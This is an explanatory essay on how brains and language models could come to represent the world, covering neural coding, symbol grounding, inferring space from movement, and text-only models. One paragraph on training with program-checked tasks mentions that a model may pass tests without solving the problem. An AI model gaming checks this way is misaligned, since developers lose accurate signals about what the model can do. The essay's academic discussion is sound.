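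At first, the brain has signals on a great many lines but no information about where the lines start, or even that they start at points on the body. An anatomist can treat the fibres of the optic nerve as labels, because tracing the nerve shows that it always comes from the eye, but the brain can't trace its own nerves. It could still detect that some lines tend to rise and fall together, or that some change whenever it sends a certain command to the muscles. If it can learn anything about the source of its signals, it has to do so from relations like these.

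Von Foerster also described an experiment on a cat that could open a food box with a lever, but only while a tone of about 1,000 hertz was sounding. Electrodes between the cat's ear and its cortex recorded a different response to the tone once the cat had learned to use it. Von Foerster concluded that the cat did not perceive the tone until it could interpret it. The recordings don't establish this, since the cat might at first have heard the tone and ignored it, but they suggest that a signal's effects in the brain depend on what the animal has learned to do with it. His broader conclusion, that the environment we perceive is our own invention, does not follow from undifferentiated encoding alone.

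### Whether a code needs a reader who already knows it

Neuroscientists often say that neurons encode features of the world. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects that a code is informative only to someone who already knows the things it refers to. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, a reply to commentators, quotes two of them, Mirski and Bickhard, who put the argument in a general form. It has roughly four steps:

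1. A code pairs signals with things, and nothing in a signal reveals what it is paired with.
2. To learn about a thing from a signal, a reader must therefore know the signal, the thing and how the two are paired.
3. A reader who knows this already represents the thing.
4. So codes can't explain how a brain comes to represent anything in the first place. If a second code supplied the reader's knowledge, it would need a reader too, and so on without end.

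Three dots stand for S in Morse code, but this helps only people who already know the letter S. Brette notes that many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays the same, so a given rate could indicate a weak stimulus that has just begun or a strong one that began a while ago. An experimenter who controls the stimulus can allow for this, but the animal has no independent access to the stimulus. Anyone who says that its brain decodes the signal therefore has to explain how the brain keeps up with the changing code.

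Several commentators tried to keep the notion of a neural code without requiring a reader. Schultz and Gava proposed that a neural code is the set of rules by which events in the world map on to neural activity. This definition needs no reader, but it leaves only covariation, and Brette points out that heart cells would then encode running speed. De-Wit and colleagues suggested that researchers should ask what the brain could decode from a signal, not what an experimenter could. Brette answers that decoding a message means turning it back into its original form, whereas a brain turns spikes into more spikes and into movements. Lehky and Sereno looked for meaning in the relations between the responses of large groups of cells. Brette replies that an observer notices these relations, and that responses do not represent a relation just by standing in it. This seems right as far as it goes, for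 the same reason that the hues of place cells would not matter unless something in the rat responded to them.

The weak point of the argument is its second step. That step holds for an experimenter, who wants to find out what a signal corresponds to, but not for the receiver in a signalling game, which learns to turn left after signal A without knowing where the food is, what A corresponds to or that there is a code. If functional accounts of content are right, A then means that the food is on the left, and no reader had to know this beforehand. The argument therefore counts against the view that correspondence alone gives a signal meaning for the system, but not against the view that meaning depends on use. One commentator, Cisek, proposed a view of this second kind, on which spikes guide the animal's interactions with the world rather than describe it. Brette is sympathetic to this view,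 and so are Mirski and Bickhard, who think representations are anticipations of what would happen if the animal interacted with its surroundings in a certain way.

A narrower form of the problem remains. Another commentary, Rahnev's *The Bayesian brain*, considers the theory that brains literally calculate the probable causes of their signals by Bayes' theorem. Such a brain would need a list of the possible stimuli and the probability that each one produces each response. Existing models assume the list, but a real brain would have to learn both the list and the probabilities. The urn example does not solve this problem, because its sender began with a list of two states.

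### Grounding names in what the senses can sort

Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), raised a similar difficulty about symbols. Imagine trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. You could look up one string of characters after another without ever finding out what any of them meant. This might be just possible for a codebreaker, who can draw on a first language and on experience of the world. Now imagine trying to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your *first* language. Harnad thinks that this is the position of any system that only manipulates symbols according to their shapes. We can interpret its symbols, but the meanings come from us. (The same worry can be raised about the lists of numbers inside a language model.)

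Harnad's solution has three stages. In the first, the system forms icons, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. By comparing icons, it can judge how similar two horses look. But horses produce endlessly many patterns, which blend into those of mules and donkeys, so icons do not let the system identify horses. The second stage therefore filters the icons, keeping only features that reliably separate horses from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from feedback about names. In the third stage, the system combines names grounded in this way. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from the string "zebra = horse & stripes", and could recognise one the first time it saw one.

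This explains how most words could get their meaning from a small stock of others, which a dictionary alone can't do. But it relies heavily on the second stage, to which there are several objections.

One objection is that the feedback about names needs a source. If a teacher provides it, the teacher's words already have meanings, as in Dretske's example of the child who learns what birds are. Harnad could avoid this by using consequences instead of names, since an animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry can learn to tell that kind from another without a teacher. A second objection is that the learned features only have to separate horses from whatever else the system has encountered. A system that has never encountered a lifelike model of a horse may put the model in the same category as horses, which raises the disjunction problem again.

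Bickhard's argument raises a third problem. A detector that responds to horses gives the system one more signal paired with something outside, and the system has only the signal. Harnad partly agrees. He says that an icon of a horse doesn't mean a horse, just as the image in a camera doesn't, and that even the name "horse" means nothing until the system can combine it with other names into propositions. But if none of the parts is about anything, it is unclear why combining them should help. Harnad answers with a test of behaviour, in which a system's ability to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to fixes what they mean. He adds that passing the test would not guarantee that the system has captured subjective meaning.

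The zebra example also leaves out action, although Harnad lists manipulating things among the abilities that a theory has to explain. Brette describes a children's book in which animals find a potty. The frog calls it a bathtub, the dog a bowl and the mouse a slide. All three could have the same image on their retinas, so a theory that starts from the image would not explain why they categorize the potty differently.

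### Changes that a system can cancel

A system that can act may also avoid the problem raised by the argument about codes. It can't compare its signals with their causes, but it can compare the commands it sends with the signals that come back. It has access to both, so it doesn't need anyone to tell it how they are paired.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea around 1900 to explain how we could arrive at the notion of space. He proposed that changes of place are the changes in our input that we can cancel by moving. If a red ball moves a metre further away from you, its image on your retina shrinks, and you can get the original image back by walking a metre towards it. But if the ball turns blue, no movement of yours will undo the change.

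Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this into a procedure by which a simulated organism could work out something about the space around it without knowing how its inputs and outputs were connected to its body. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which re-implements the procedure, gives the central formula as

d = p + e − b

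Here *p* is the number of independent ways the input can vary when only the body moves, *e* is the number when only the surroundings change, and *b* is the number when both happen. The result, *d*, is the number of independent changes that the organism can cancel.

For a toy case, imagine a camera that points straight down at a picture on a table. The camera can slide left and right, slide forwards and backwards, and go in and out of focus, so *p* is 3. The picture can slide in the same two directions, and one spot of its ink can fade, so *e* is also 3. If both the camera and the picture change, we might expect six kinds of variation. But sliding the picture to the left changes the input in the same way as sliding the camera to the right. Only four kinds are really different (two slides, blurring and fading), so *b* is 4 and

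d = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2

The camera can cancel only the two slides. It can't cancel the fading of the ink by moving, and no change to the picture looks like a loss of focus.

The formula is a standard fact of linear algebra. Each small change in the input is a list of numbers, one for every sensor. The changes that the body can cause form one set, and the changes that the surroundings can cause form another. The size of a set is the number of independent directions it contains. Adding the sizes of the two sets counts the directions they share twice, so subtracting the size of the combined set leaves the number of shared directions. The system can cancel changes in these directions, because if it can cause a small change by moving one way, it can undo that change by moving the opposite way.

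To find the three numbers, the system must first exclude signals about its own posture, which it can identify because they never change while it sends no new commands. If it kept them, no change would count as cancelled, because walking after the ball would restore the image but not the feeling in the legs. The system then records many small changes in the remaining signals under each of the three conditions and uses a standard calculation to count the independent directions in each set of records.

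*d* counts independent movements, not the dimensions of space. A rigid object can move in three independent ways on a flat surface (two slides and a turn) and in six ways in ordinary space (three slides and three turns). In the camera example, *d* is 2 only because nothing can turn. If the camera and the picture could both rotate, *p* and *e* would be 4, *b* would be 5 and *d* would be 3, even though the table would still be flat.

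### The rat's head

In a follow-up, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested an improved version of the algorithm on a simulated rat's head. The head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers, and was surrounded by nine sources that it could sense. The simulation mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 inputs, so that no input came from just one eye, ear or whisker. Random mixtures of the algorithm's 300 motor signals controlled 16 features of the head, such as its position, the direction of each eye and the opening of the eyelids.

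The algorithm found 14 independent ways to change its input by moving, not 16, because narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelid both reduce the light entering an eye. It found 27 ways in which the surroundings could change the input, which is correct for nine sources that can each move in three directions. Together, the two sets had 35 independent directions, so they shared 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for rigid movements in three-dimensional space.

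Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018) used a simpler head in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*. The head could turn but not change position, and the lights around it stayed at a fixed distance.

| System | Body only (*p*) | Surroundings only (*e*) | Both (*b*) | Can cancel (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera over a picture | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rat's head | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |
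| Head that can only turn | 9 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

The last row gives the correct values, which the method did not always find. It worked well when no movement was larger than a millionth of a degree, but got steadily worse as movements grew larger. The formula adds the effects of movements together, which is accurate only when the movements are very small. A well-known technique for curved data did no better by itself, and never got the first and third numbers right. Laflaquière and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent adjust how it explores, so that its records vary by similar amounts in every direction.

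Philipona and colleagues' algorithm also worked out which motor commands produced the six changes. Random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids in an uncoordinated way, whereas these commands moved the head as a rigid whole. The algorithm could not yet separate slides from turns, but it had found commands it could use, which an outsider's label would not have given it. If it had found only the number 6, the earlier complaint about codes would be a good objection, because the number is informative about space only to a person who knows how rigid objects move.

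### From cancelling changes to finding one's way

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) describes a simulated agent that slides a small retina around inside its body and has signals that vary with the retina's position in a distorted way. The agent scans a scene, jumps to a new place and scans again. Whenever the whole input from the retina matches an input from the first scan, the agent records the position signals from both occasions. The resulting list of pairs works as a rule for converting old positions into new ones.

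The rule depends on the jump but not on what is in the scene, so after the agent had found the rule for the movement of a circle of lights, it could recognise the same movement in a square, a triangle or a star. If the scene was stretched as well as moved, the agent found less than 3% as many matching pairs. It could therefore tell a change of place from a change of shape, although no designer had written that distinction into its inputs.

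In a related simulation, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) gave a robot arm a retina at its tip and had it learn which of its postures put the retina in the same place. The overall shape of the set of positions it learned was a flat plane combined with a circle, which is correct because the retina could be anywhere on a plane and face in any direction.

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, had the more practical aim of getting a simulated robot to find its way around without being told what its sensors measured or what its motor signals did. The robot had a ring of distance sensors similar to sonar. Its learning program first analysed how the motor signals affected the sensors, and from this worked out one control signal for each way the robot could move. It then generated possible features of the sensor readings, tested which were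 useful, and learned how the robot's movements changed them, which allowed it to find and follow paths. Finally, it replaced continuous movement with a limited set of actions that led from one distinct state to another, much as a route can be a series of turns at junctions. In later work on physical robots, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, called this the solution to "a very restricted version" of the problem.

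Action could also help give meaning to a single signal. Imagine an agent that looks at a picture through a small window. It has units that each respond to lines at a particular angle, but no information about which angle goes with which unit. It gets a reward when it moves its gaze and the same unit stays active. If the active unit responds to diagonal lines, it stays active when the gaze moves along the line, but becomes inactive when the gaze moves across the line and the line leaves the window. The agent should therefore learn to move diagonally when that unit is active, and its action would match the line's direction. This works only if the agent has to keep moving, because staying still would also keep the input constant.

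This would make the unit's use depend on the angle of the line, which undifferentiated encoding seemed to hide. Whether the unit would then represent the angle depends on one's theory of content. On a functional account, there is a good case that it would, because the reward comes only when the movement fits the line.

### What survives relabelling

Philipona and colleagues prove a result about how much such methods can recover. It concerns the joint changes to body and surroundings that leave the input exactly as it was, such as the ball moving away while you follow it. Two sets of sensors have all such changes in common if and only if the signals of either set can be converted into those of the other without loss. So these changes are the same however the senses encode the world, and they include everything about the relation between movement and input that does not depend on the encoding.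 For example, the reading of a light sensor near a single small lamp depends on how the sensor works, but any such sensor gives equal readings at all points equally far from the lamp.

The system can therefore discover a structure, but not what has that structure. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* describes an agent in a world made only of sounds. Raising every note by the same amount corresponds to moving a scene sideways, and the agent learns a notion of displacement in pitch that is just like displacement in space. If the two worlds gave an agent exactly the same pattern of inputs and outputs, it could not find out which one it was in, whatever it did. The structure is still not trivial in the way Newman's argument would suggest, because it concerns a definite relation between actions and the inputs that follow them.

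The methods also work only under certain conditions. The agent must be able to act, and what it finds depends on which actions it has. The agent with the sliding retina could not rotate the retina, so it treated an object's position as spatial but not its orientation. The surroundings must also be varied enough that moving changes the input. In a 1970 experiment, kittens raised among vertical stripes were later blind to the movement of horizontal objects. The rat's head also needed the surroundings to stay still during the first stage, which its designers arranged. A real animal would have to find out when nothing else was moving, perhaps by repeating a movement and checking that it got the same input.

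Most importantly, the relation between actions and inputs has to be stable. Pierce and Kuipers also assume that small changes in a motor signal nearly always have small effects. Prism glasses alter the relation once, and someone who wears them can learn the new one. If the relation changed at random every few seconds, what an agent learned from one movement would not help it predict the effect of the next.

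## Whether a system trained only on text can represent the world

A language model that learns only from text can't walk towards a ball or move its gaze to see what changes. Its input also differs from a retina's because people have already used the words to talk about things. Representing the world could be harder for the model because it has access only to words, or easier because those words already have meanings.

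### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued for the first view with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics listens in. It knows no English and has no experience of the things the messages describe, but it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

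When A mentions coconuts, the octopus sends back the sort of thing B would have sent. Yet it seems wrong to say that the octopus is thinking or talking about coconuts. The intuition rests on roughly four premises:

1. The octopus receives only the forms of the messages, so it can learn only which forms go with which.
2. Meaning connects a form with something outside language. (Bender and Koller have in mind mainly what a speaker intends to communicate.)
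3. A system can represent a thing outside language only if its states have the right causal or informational link to that thing.
4. Patterns among forms don't supply such a link.

If all four are true, the octopus represents telegraph signals at most, and the same goes for a model trained on text. Williams notes that Bender and Koller used the example to ask about understanding English, but that it raises a similar problem for internal representations.

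The fourth premise looks the weakest. Some state of the octopus correlates with A's uses of "coconut", and A sometimes uses the word when coconuts are present. Williams replies that the link between the word and coconuts is often very loose, because we constantly talk about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. That is a good reason to doubt that "coconut" indicates a coconut nearby, but a weaker reason to doubt that text carries information about coconuts in general, since people mostly write that coconuts grow on palms because coconuts do grow on palms.

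### Words that borrow their reference

People also use words for things they have never encountered. Most people who mention the mathematician Giuseppe Peano have only read his name in books. According to externalists about language, the name still refers to Peano when they use it because its history leads back through other speakers to people who knew him.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the strings in a language model's input have histories that connect them to things. When a model writes "Peano", the word can therefore refer to Peano even if the model has no access to that history. On this view, the model's words get their reference from the community whose texts it learned from, not from whoever is chatting with it.

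*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word's meaning from earlier speakers requires an intention as well as a history. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the earlier speakers used it for. If a model has no intentions, it can't borrow names in this way.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model only passes on other people's meanings, as a library does. They argue that even a very simple program, which picks each word by how often it followed the previous few, can produce meaningful text. The library view is harder to defend when a model makes up a new name for a new thing, because the name has no earlier use to borrow from.

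If the word "Peano" refers to Peano even when a word-counting program prints it, then the fact that a system's words refer to him is poor evidence that its activations, or anything else inside it, represent him.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's internal states, as well as its words, can be about things outside language without anyone interpreting them. These states are vectors, or lists of numbers, so the question is Harnad's symbol grounding problem applied to vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that some models' vectors can be about such things, but they don't claim that these models understand anything or have minds.

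They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | a store of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds connect it to further representations, which help only if they are themselves about dogs. A stored image of a dog, for example, raises the same question as the word "dog". Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that words like "and" may be an exception, because their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but argues that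 the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They think models can meet the first condition through text, much as most people rely on what others say to think about enriched uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, because the obvious function of a model trained on text is to predict the next word.

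Their main argument is based on the further training that chatbots receive. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, and training then makes the chosen answers more probable. Some internal states will persist through this training because they carry information that helps produce true answers. Carrying this information is then the function of those states, even if the model still gets some answers wrong.

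The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this further training contributes little to what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if they had content only because of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and content are separate, since many simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive output without any. This seems right, but their view oddly implies that if a model trained only to predict text happened to end up with the same weights as a chatbot, it would lack any content the chatbot gets from its further training, just as the lucky network lacked the functions of its trained twin.

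Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text could sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. The Othello network is an example, since keeping track of the board helped it predict moves. But they note that games have fixed rules and pieces, while ordinary text is much messier, so they expect such cases only in limited domains.

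### Harnad's objection

Harnad replied in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), after skimming the paper. He accepts that most words don't need a direct connection to things. According to research he cites, someone who had grounded about 1,000 words directly could learn every other word in a dictionary from definitions. But those first words can't get their meaning from other words. For Harnad, a person grounds them by being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to. A blind person can learn about colour from sighted people because the blind person has already grounded other words in direct experience. A text-only model has grounded none, so Harnad concludes that its words mean something to us but not to the model. He thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things would have a better chance.

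The comparison with uranium has a weakness, because someone who has never seen enriched uranium has still seen metal and lifted heavy objects, whereas a text-only model gets everything from what people have written. In 2026, looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accepted that this complete dependence on people makes such a model substantially different from animals.

A model trained only on text may still be connected to the world, because text about apples can be traced back to people who have picked and eaten them, whereas dictionary definitions lead only to more definitions. The disagreement is over whether the system itself must have direct contact with things like apples. Harnad says it must, partly because he is asking what words mean *to* the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking whether the model's states are about anything, and they count a brain cell that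 detects edges as representing edges although the cell understands nothing. Each side could be right about its own question. But even if we set understanding aside, we still need evidence that a model's states have the function of tracking apples and not just the word "apple".

### Countries, capitals and vector addition

Williams asks what such evidence would look like if representations work by sharing structure with the world. As with the colour words, a model's match with the world could be a by-product of its match with word statistics. To rule this out, we have to show that the model exploits its match with the world.

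Some evidence supports one part of this, that models respond to relations among their activations. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how language models answer questions about capitals when the prompt includes an example, such as France and Paris. Certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the model's answer to a question about Poland from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

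Suppose that an activation had only two numbers. If Poland were (2, 1) and Warsaw were (2, 4), adding (0, 3) to Poland would give Warsaw. If China were (5, 1) and Beijing were (5, 4), adding (0, 3) to China would give Beijing. The researchers tested whether real models work similarly by taking the vector from the Polish question and adding it when the model was about to name another country. Adding it could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

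The intervention often moved the right capital higher in the model's ranking of possible next words without changing its answer. It had no effect in 37% of cases, though this figure was lower for other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Williams takes the study as a sign that some models respond to relations between vectors, but doesn't think it fully explains how they do so.

Even if the result were perfect, the added vector could stand for the relation between a country and its capital, or for a relation between their names.

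Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks we should not draw a sharp line between language and the world. The word "Paris" occurs near "Louvre" and "France" because of what people have built, visited and argued about. Rhee therefore proposes that models may inherit a derivative kind of reference through language. On this proposal, a word refers through a "referential profile", an organised set of uses, distinctions, inferences and corrections. A model that has learned such profiles from text can use context to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee denies that this amounts to human reference.

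The proposal helps explain how a borrowed name could guide what a model does, which the word's history alone doesn't explain. But a model could also distinguish the two cities by learning which words occur together. To find out whether the model's states track the facts or only what people write, we need a case where the two differ.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly. Most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer, "Warsaw", is now a failure if its task is to give the correct capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

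So we need to know what counts as success before we can tell whether a match with the world explains the model's success. On the historical account that Williams adopts from Shea, what counts as success depends on the feedback that shaped the model. Next-word training rewarded "Warsaw" because people wrote it, and would have rewarded a false answer if people had regularly written that instead. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise grant that this first stage of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, although they argue that language models meet the main conditions in several theories of representation.

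A model whose task is to predict words could still represent facts about the world to help it predict. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. If the next word should name a capital, the model might first work out the correct one and then adjust its answer to the writer's likely mistake.

The case also suggests a limit to the argument that tracking situations makes prediction efficient. The legal moves in Othello depend on the actual board, but what people write about Poland's capital depends more directly on their beliefs about it than on the fact itself. A network that efficiently summarised the text might therefore track a common belief rather than the fact. The two usually agree, so we shouldn't expect the network's ordinary answers to show which it tracks.

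Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's activations represent the real capitals or word statistics. A researcher would change the activations to better match the real capitals, then separately change them to better match word statistics, and compare the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. The researcher should measure performance by how well the model predicts the next word if it was trained only on text, and by how many of its answers are true if it was trained to give accurate answers.

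The Sydney example tests only a crude kind of statistic, though. A model could also learn that people usually name Canberra after the words "the capital of Australia is". Ruling out this more sophisticated alternative would take a test closer to the Polish case.

In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in two models' activations that correlated with latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its real coordinates, the models became much worse at identifying its country. Pushing the activations towards the real coordinates improved performance only slightly. Williams points out that neither model had received human feedback, so their success should depend on what people were likely to write, not on geography. The experiment also made no comparison with word statistics. It is evidence that the models use something map-like, but not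 that the match with the real map explains their success.

### What different kinds of training select for

The Polish case turns out differently for different kinds of training:

| Training | What the feedback depends on | Is "Warsaw" still a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | what people wrote next | yes |
| Human ratings of accuracy | whether raters judged the answer true | no, if truth explains their ratings |
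| Tasks that a program checks | whether the answer passed the check | depends on the check |
| Actions in the world | whether the action worked | no, if the action depends on where the capital is |

Williams thinks that human feedback can give a model the task of telling the truth, and so do Coelho Mollo and Millière. Raters prefer true answers *because* they are true, whereas in next-word training truth is only correlated with the right word.

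But raters can reward only what seems true to them. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would have preferred "Warsaw" too. Many models also learn from a second network that predicts the raters' preferences, which adds another step between the facts and the feedback. Whether training selected for truth or for sounding right resembles the earlier question of whether a frog's cell means a fly or a pattern on the frog's retina. Training arguably selected for truth where raters looked up the facts and for sounding right where they went by their impression of the answer, so a single model could have states of both kinds.

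Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. Whether code passes a test depends on what the code does when it runs, not on what anyone would write or believe about it. This training gives a model's states a fairly clear opportunity to acquire functions that concern something outside text, even if only a running program. But a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Its training would then have selected for passing tests rather than solving problems, much as the network that labelled wolves learned to detect snow.

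Actions could connect a system to the world even more directly. Suppose an agent learns to deliver documents to governments, and its training rewards it only when they arrive. If Poland's government moved out of Warsaw, a package sent to its old address would go to an empty building. The delivery would fail by the standard used to train the agent, even if people still wrote that the government was in Warsaw.

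A system's ability to represent the world depends on the feedback it gets in training, not on having a camera or a robot arm. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks down requests such as cleaning up a spilled drink into steps for a robot. The language model got no further training on whether the robot succeeded, so the two conclude that the robot's body gave the model's states no new content.

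They also doubt that CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions, represents more than the matching requires. That seems a little harsh given their argument about predicting text. Tracking whether a photograph shows a dog is presumably an efficient way to match it with a caption about a dog. If the Othello network can develop states about the board because they are efficient, it is unclear why CLIP couldn't develop states about dogs for the same reason.

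By 2026 many models could take in images and act through software tools, so systems that only predict text had become less typical. In their later discussion, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these on images, language, movements and the robot's bodily states together. Some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. These models therefore fit the functional account much better than SayCan does, and they come closer to what Harnad asked for, although he wanted a robot with human-scale abilities.

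An agent may combine a language model with a stored memory, a search tool and a program that decides when to call each, which makes it less clear which part has the content. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the agent found the news through a search, the whole system could send a package to the right city while the language model's weights still made "Warsaw" the more likely answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content from different histories. They add that this content may not match human concepts at all. For example, a state that helps an agent deliver documents might track something like *where packages for this government get accepted*, for which we have no ordinary word.

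## The solipsism objection: whether meaning can reach beyond the signals

Feedback reaches a system only as more signals. When a package fails to arrive, a delivery agent gets a lower score, and when a frog catches a fly, its brain gets more spikes. So one might doubt that a system's states can ever be about things beyond its signals, such as packages or flies, whatever its training or evolution rewarded.

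Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own mind. The solipsism objection doesn't go that far. It runs as follows:

1. A system has access only to its own signals.
2. What its signals can mean depends only on what it has access to.
3. So its signals can only mean other signals.

If this is right, the internal state that makes a frog snap at a fly means at most a certain pattern of firing in the optic nerve. A person's thoughts about flies would likewise mean at most certain patterns of sensory signals.

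In the epistemic version of the objection, a thought can mean *there is a fly*, but the thinker couldn't be justified in believing it, because the same signals could have had some other cause. In the semantic version, nobody can think about flies. The two are hard to combine, because a person has to be able to think about flies to doubt that there are any.

The semantic version is also hard to state about oneself. A biologist can say that a frog has access only to its signals, because the biologist can talk about both the signals and the pond. But if the objection also applies to the biologist, the word "pond" means only some of the biologist's signals, and the statement no longer contrasts the signals with anything. This is a good reason to suspect that one of the premises is false, though it doesn't show which one.

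### Radical constructivism

Radical constructivists hold that an organism builds its knowledge to organise its own experience, and that this knowledge does not copy an independent world. Von Glasersfeld and Varela (1987) argue for this in *Problems of Knowledge and Cognizing Organisms*, starting with a frog that leaps when a shadow falls near it. An observer can see both the shadow and the frog, and so can say that the shadow caused the leap. But we can't look at ourselves from outside our own experience, so we have no independent access to whatever causes our perceptions. They conclude that "what we are thinking or talking about is under all circumstances our experience".

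The frog example alone doesn't establish the conclusion. If we can't compare our perceptions with their causes, we have a reason to doubt that the two match, but concluding that our perceptions are about experience also requires the second premise. The frog can't compare its signals with the shadow either, yet on a functional account its signals can still be about things in the pond. Von Glasersfeld and Varela would answer that the frog and the shadow are both parts of the observer's experience, but that answer assumes the view the example was meant to support.

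They also compare knowledge to a living organism. Many different organisms can survive in the same environment, so survival doesn't make any of them a description of it. Likewise, they argue, ideas that have survived every test so far are "viable" but need not depict anything independent of us. This is a serious point about whether our ideas are accurate, but an idea has to be about something to be inaccurate.

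The biologist Humberto Maturana, whose work they draw on, warned that "anything said is said by an observer". That is true, but what an observer says need not be about the observer, just as few letters are about their writers. They also give the example of a hormone, which carries a message for a cell only because of how the cell is organised. This fits the functional accounts well, which also make content depend on the receiver. But the cell's organisation could make the hormone a signal about some other part of the body rather than about the cell itself.

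The constructivists disagree about whether there are grounds for treating other people as independently real. Von Foerster imagines a gentleman in a bowler hat who insists that he is the only reality and that everything else exists in his imagination. His imaginary universe contains figures much like himself, each of whom could insist on the same thing. Von Foerster appeals to a principle that rejects any claim that holds for each of two cases separately but not for both together, so the gentleman has to give up his claim if he accepts the principle. But von Foerster admits that the principle is not logically necessary and cannot be proved, so the gentleman is free to reject it. Von Glasersfeld and Varela see no logical justification for treating other people as independently real, however natural it may be to do so.

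### Methodological solipsism

A more limited kind of solipsism comes from cognitive psychology. *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (Fodor, 1980) starts from the view that mental processes are computations. A computation depends on the form of its symbols, roughly their shapes, and not on whether they are true or what they refer to, so it would run the same way if a demon supplied the same inputs.

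Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that simulated moving blocks on command and answered questions about them. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had arranged the machine's memory states as if they did. Fodor says that all the program's beliefs were false and compares it to a computer dreaming that it is a robot. He also holds that a machine which correctly answers a question about the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts has not referred to Roberts, because its computations are the same whether or not anyone interprets them as being about him. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, since the program's beliefs about blocks can be false only if they really are about blocks.

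The strategy is to explain behaviour without mentioning what thoughts refer to. Suppose John wants to meet a woman who lives next door, but he believes she lives in Latvia. If we know only that she is the person he wants to meet, we can't predict that he will knock on his neighbour's door. His behaviour depends on how he represents her, so a psychologist trying to predict it needs to know how he represents her but doesn't need to know where she actually lives.

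Fodor still holds that thoughts are about things in the world. He says that his thoughts about Roberts are about Roberts because of something in how the two of them are causally related. He therefore accepts a version of the first premise, that mental processes respond only to the forms of symbols, but rejects the second. He doubts that there could be a useful science of these relations, because it would have to wait for the other sciences to describe everything people can think about. That seems too pessimistic, since biologists studied how animals digest food long before chemists had finished describing food.

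### Twin Earth and the brain in a vat

Externalists about content reject the second premise. They hold that causes and history help determine what a state is about, whether or not the system has access to them. The functional accounts of the frog's signal are externalist in this sense, because they make the signal's content depend partly on what the frog's ancestors ate, which the frog does not know.

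Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is the best-known argument for externalism about words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes how other philosophers extended it to thoughts. Oscar lives on Earth and doesn't know any chemistry. His double, Toscar, lives on a planet just like Earth except that a different liquid, XYZ, fills its lakes and comes out of its taps. XYZ looks and tastes like water. Each man points at a glass and says "That is water." Putnam judges that Oscar's word is true only of H₂O and Toscar's only of XYZ, even if both men live in 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the liquids apart. The two men are alike on the inside, so what is inside them can't be all that determines what they mean. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the doubles could not be exactly alike, but the argument would work as well with a metal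 that neither man has touched.)

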